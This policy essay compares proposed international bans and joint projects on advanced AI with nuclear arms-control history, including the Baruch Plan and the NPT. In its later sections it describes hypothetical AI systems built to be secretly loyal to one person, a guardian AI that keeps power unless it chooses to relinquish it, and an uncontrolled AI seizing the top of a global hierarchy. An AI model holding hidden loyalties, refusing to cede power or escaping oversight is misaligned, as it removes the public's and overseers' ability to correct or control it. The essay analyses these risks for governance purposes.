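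The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted protection from terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. By then, the two original parties no longer worried only about each other. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if a country outside it began to catch up. Finke recommends letting members leave at four months' notice with this case in mind. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, which makes leaving harder but gives an outsider much longer to get ahead.

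### Ending the ban

A monopoly would be easier to accept if it were temporary, though the 200 years Goertzel gives his AI nanny is a long time to call temporary. Deciding what should end the monopoly is the hard part. In the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke compared, governments wrote rules for a member that wanted to leave early, but never set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded.

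Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their ban. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems and agreement that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project that could develop AI cautiously. World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. These conditions are reasonable, but a government that wanted to keep the ban could always say that one of them had not been fully met.

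Finke judges possible conditions for ending the ban by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when someone has met them, whether governments keep enough freedom, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. The first matters most, and it tends to conflict with the second. A fixed end date, for example, is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the ban to lapse would also prepare for that date, so a race could begin when it arrived.

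Ending the ban after a period without AI accidents would tie the decision to actual harm, but someone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause an accident on purpose. Even if nobody did, the accident record would provide little evidence about more powerful systems, because the ban would have kept them from being built.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions after five years, they could agree to extend it by two years or let the restrictions end.

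Under Finke's plan, the ban expires if governments deadlock, so a government that wanted to resume development could end it by refusing every proposal. Under MIRI's, the ban continues until the United States and China both agree to loosen it, so either could prolong it by refusing. Someone who thinks one unsafe project could kill everyone will prefer MIRI's default, while someone who fears a permanent enforcer will prefer Finke's.

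Five years is also long enough for the limits to weaken enough to matter. If the operations needed fell threefold each year, matching a 10^24-operation run would take only about 4 × 10^21 operations by the end of the term, which is below the level that MIRI's inspectors would supervise. The members would have to tighten the limits during the term just to keep them as effective as they were at the start.

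Governments can end inspections by no longer paying the inspectors, but a guardian AI built to be militarily stronger than every government would give up power only if it chose to.

### The Baruch Plan

The third way out is to share the monopoly. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy. The committee's advisers, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March, as Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) recounts.

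The advisers didn't think a ban with inspectors would be enough. They considered competition between nations in atomic energy a grave danger in itself, so the first principle in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was that nations should not compete in "intrinsically dangerous activities". An international Atomic Development Authority would take over these activities, and nations could do the safer work. The authority would spread its stockpiles and plants among countries to maintain a strategic balance, presumably so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its soil.

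According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the advisers also wanted the authority to be "in the very forefront of technical competence", because an organisation that only did enforcement wouldn't know enough to recognise a new threat. They proposed a monopoly on capability that belonged to everyone. Once the monopoly was fully working, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains, no nation would own atomic weapons, their raw materials or the plants to make them, and the United States would have lost nearly all of its advantage.

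Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He had accepted most of it but added enforcement terms that the advisers had deliberately left out. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons instead.

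The Americans wanted a working system of control before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs banned before they accepted control. Each order made sense for the country proposing it. The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States was still armed. If the bombs were banned first, as the Soviets wanted, the United States would have disarmed with no way of knowing whether anyone else was building one.

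The Soviet Union also had good reason to keep its veto. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could expect to lose in any body that decided by majority. It used its position on the Security Council to block the plan.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's papers to show what Soviet leaders were thinking. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly and warned that other countries might answer American bombs with their own, "and perhaps something else". Privately, he told Stalin that the Soviet position looked weak because it contained nothing about international control. Stalin agreed to add some. But he had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb,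 and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

A fairer plan would have taken away Molotov's best argument, but it might still have failed, because Stalin expected to have his own bomb within a few years and probably wouldn't have changed his mind. China's AI laboratories are only months behind American ones, which gives Beijing a similar reason to keep going. But a deal on AI has one advantage, because nobody can yet be confident that a superintelligence would do what its owner wanted, as Stalin could be about an atomic bomb.

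### The bargain that lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limited the spread of the bomb without trying to end the monopoly. It allows five member states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all the others, which must also accept inspections. In return, the others have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five have promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

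By the standards of arms control, this unequal bargain has succeeded. Finke counts 190 members, and only North Korea has ever withdrawn. The others gained some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs, and many already had the protection of a nuclear ally.

The states without bombs still have a serious complaint. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave them a chance to demand progress on disarmament before renewing it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and more than thirty years later the five still have their weapons. Many governments want a more equal arrangement, and 95 have signed a later treaty banning all nuclear weapons. India never joined the original treaty, and has long objected to a rule that lets countries keep the bomb because they tested it early. It would have much the same objection to an AI treaty that favoured the first country to build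 AGI.

How well the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked depends on what it was supposed to guarantee. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested bombs after it took effect, and Israel is widely believed to have them. These failures look tolerable because the world has survived them and people once feared there would be dozens of nuclear states. But if one unsafe AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed to prevent it.

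A monopoly on superintelligence would also be harder to tolerate than one on nuclear weapons. The five nuclear states deter one another, and none of them can use its weapons to run another country's economy. A single owner of superintelligence might face neither limit, and it could withhold cures for diseases as well as weapons.

### Joint AGI projects

Modern proposals for sharing resemble the Acheson–Lilienthal report but leave more of the power with the United States. The most detailed, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is modelled on Intelsat. Intelsat was the organisation through which the United States and other countries built the first global communications satellite network. Nine countries would found the AGI project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China,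 could buy shares later.

The plan's stated aim is a monopoly, at least for a while. Members would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. Being alone at the frontier would let the project slow down during the most dangerous period and protect its models from theft more easily. Amodei's critics considered a much looser arrangement among companies to be a cartel.

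The founders would check one another partly through the hardware. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to a kill switch. The project would encrypt its models and split them into parts, so no founder could take a model and run it alone. Forethought doubts that the US government would accept the kill switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only the chips it owned.

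The votes are less evenly divided. The United States would have 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, and so could four other founders together. China could not block them even if it bought the entire 23%.

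Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join. That may be realistic, but Moscow rejected a plan under which a majority of countries could outvote it, and under this one the United States could usually outvote everyone else combined. If China stayed outside the project and obeyed the rules, it would receive a share of the profits and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, but it would have no way to enforce that promise if the project succeeded.

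Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues partly from arithmetic for leaving authoritarian states without much formal power. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from that coalition to the whole world multiplies it by only 80. This is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but it would be hard to justify the coalition this way to the 7.9 billion people it doesn't represent.

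The terms would be temporary. Members would have to settle on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This delay is sensible because people will know more by then and could use AI to help them think. But whoever controlled the project would then be in a much stronger bargaining position than when the others signed.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes less sweeping ideas. A joint project might restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, and encourage others, such as forecasting. Or the United States might pause for one month when AI crossed an agreed threshold, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month seems short, since the UN commission spent more than six months on the Baruch Plan without solving its main problem.

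Forethought's note on the joint project calls it tentatively desirable. The note adds that its author has since become more hesitant, partly because AI may improve its own software less explosively than expected and companies may solve alignment for commercial reasons.

### Who might seize the monopoly

The greatest danger of a single project may come from the people who run it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to turn up for work. If AI could do these jobs, a leader could seize power without persuading many people to help.

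A small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that put the president's orders above the law. The head of an AI company might have its systems make their successors secretly loyal to that person, until an army bought robots with the same loyalty. Or a few people might keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover or design weapons for it. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, so the plotters wouldn't have to control every robot in the army.

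Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if there is only one frontier project, because nobody outside would have both the expertise to spot a hidden loyalty and a comparable AI to resist with. It advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also concludes that centralising is probably bad on balance, because of the power it would concentrate, though it says nobody should be confident either way. It argues that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. A single project might also be easier to guard, but it would be a more tempting target.

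These conclusions are a problem for the rival-project rule. The best protection against a coup is to give several independent groups access to powerful AI, and the rule exists to prevent that. A partial compromise is to share the use of AI but not the means of making it. One project could train the models, while many companies adapted them and competed to sell the results. Customers, courts and opposition parties would then have good AI too, but only as long as the project kept supplying it.

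Supporters of a ban reply that a race may concentrate power even more. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. If the project's AI quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other military and stop others from building a superintelligence. A private company is less likely to get that far because its government could take it over first, but the government would then hold the power. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace a world of independent countries with a hierarchy, and that an AI nobody controlled might put itself at the top.

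The strength of this reply depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly others can copy it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that an explosion could severely weaken checks on power, but notes that they might survive if the technology spread. If rivals stay a few months behind and those months don't matter much, a race leaves several powerful groups to restrain one another, and a ban would replace them with one enforcer. But if a few months are enough for a decisive lead, the race also gives a monopoly to whoever happens to finish first.

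The risk of abuse also depends on the kind of enforcer. Treaty inspectors could abuse their power, but a government that wanted to turn them against its own citizens would need thousands of them to cooperate. A guardian AI would not need that cooperation, and neither would the controllers of a joint AGI project once AI did most of its work. Forethought's note on centralisation asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances. The founders' kill switches could, but only until the project had factories and weapons that could run without the data centres.
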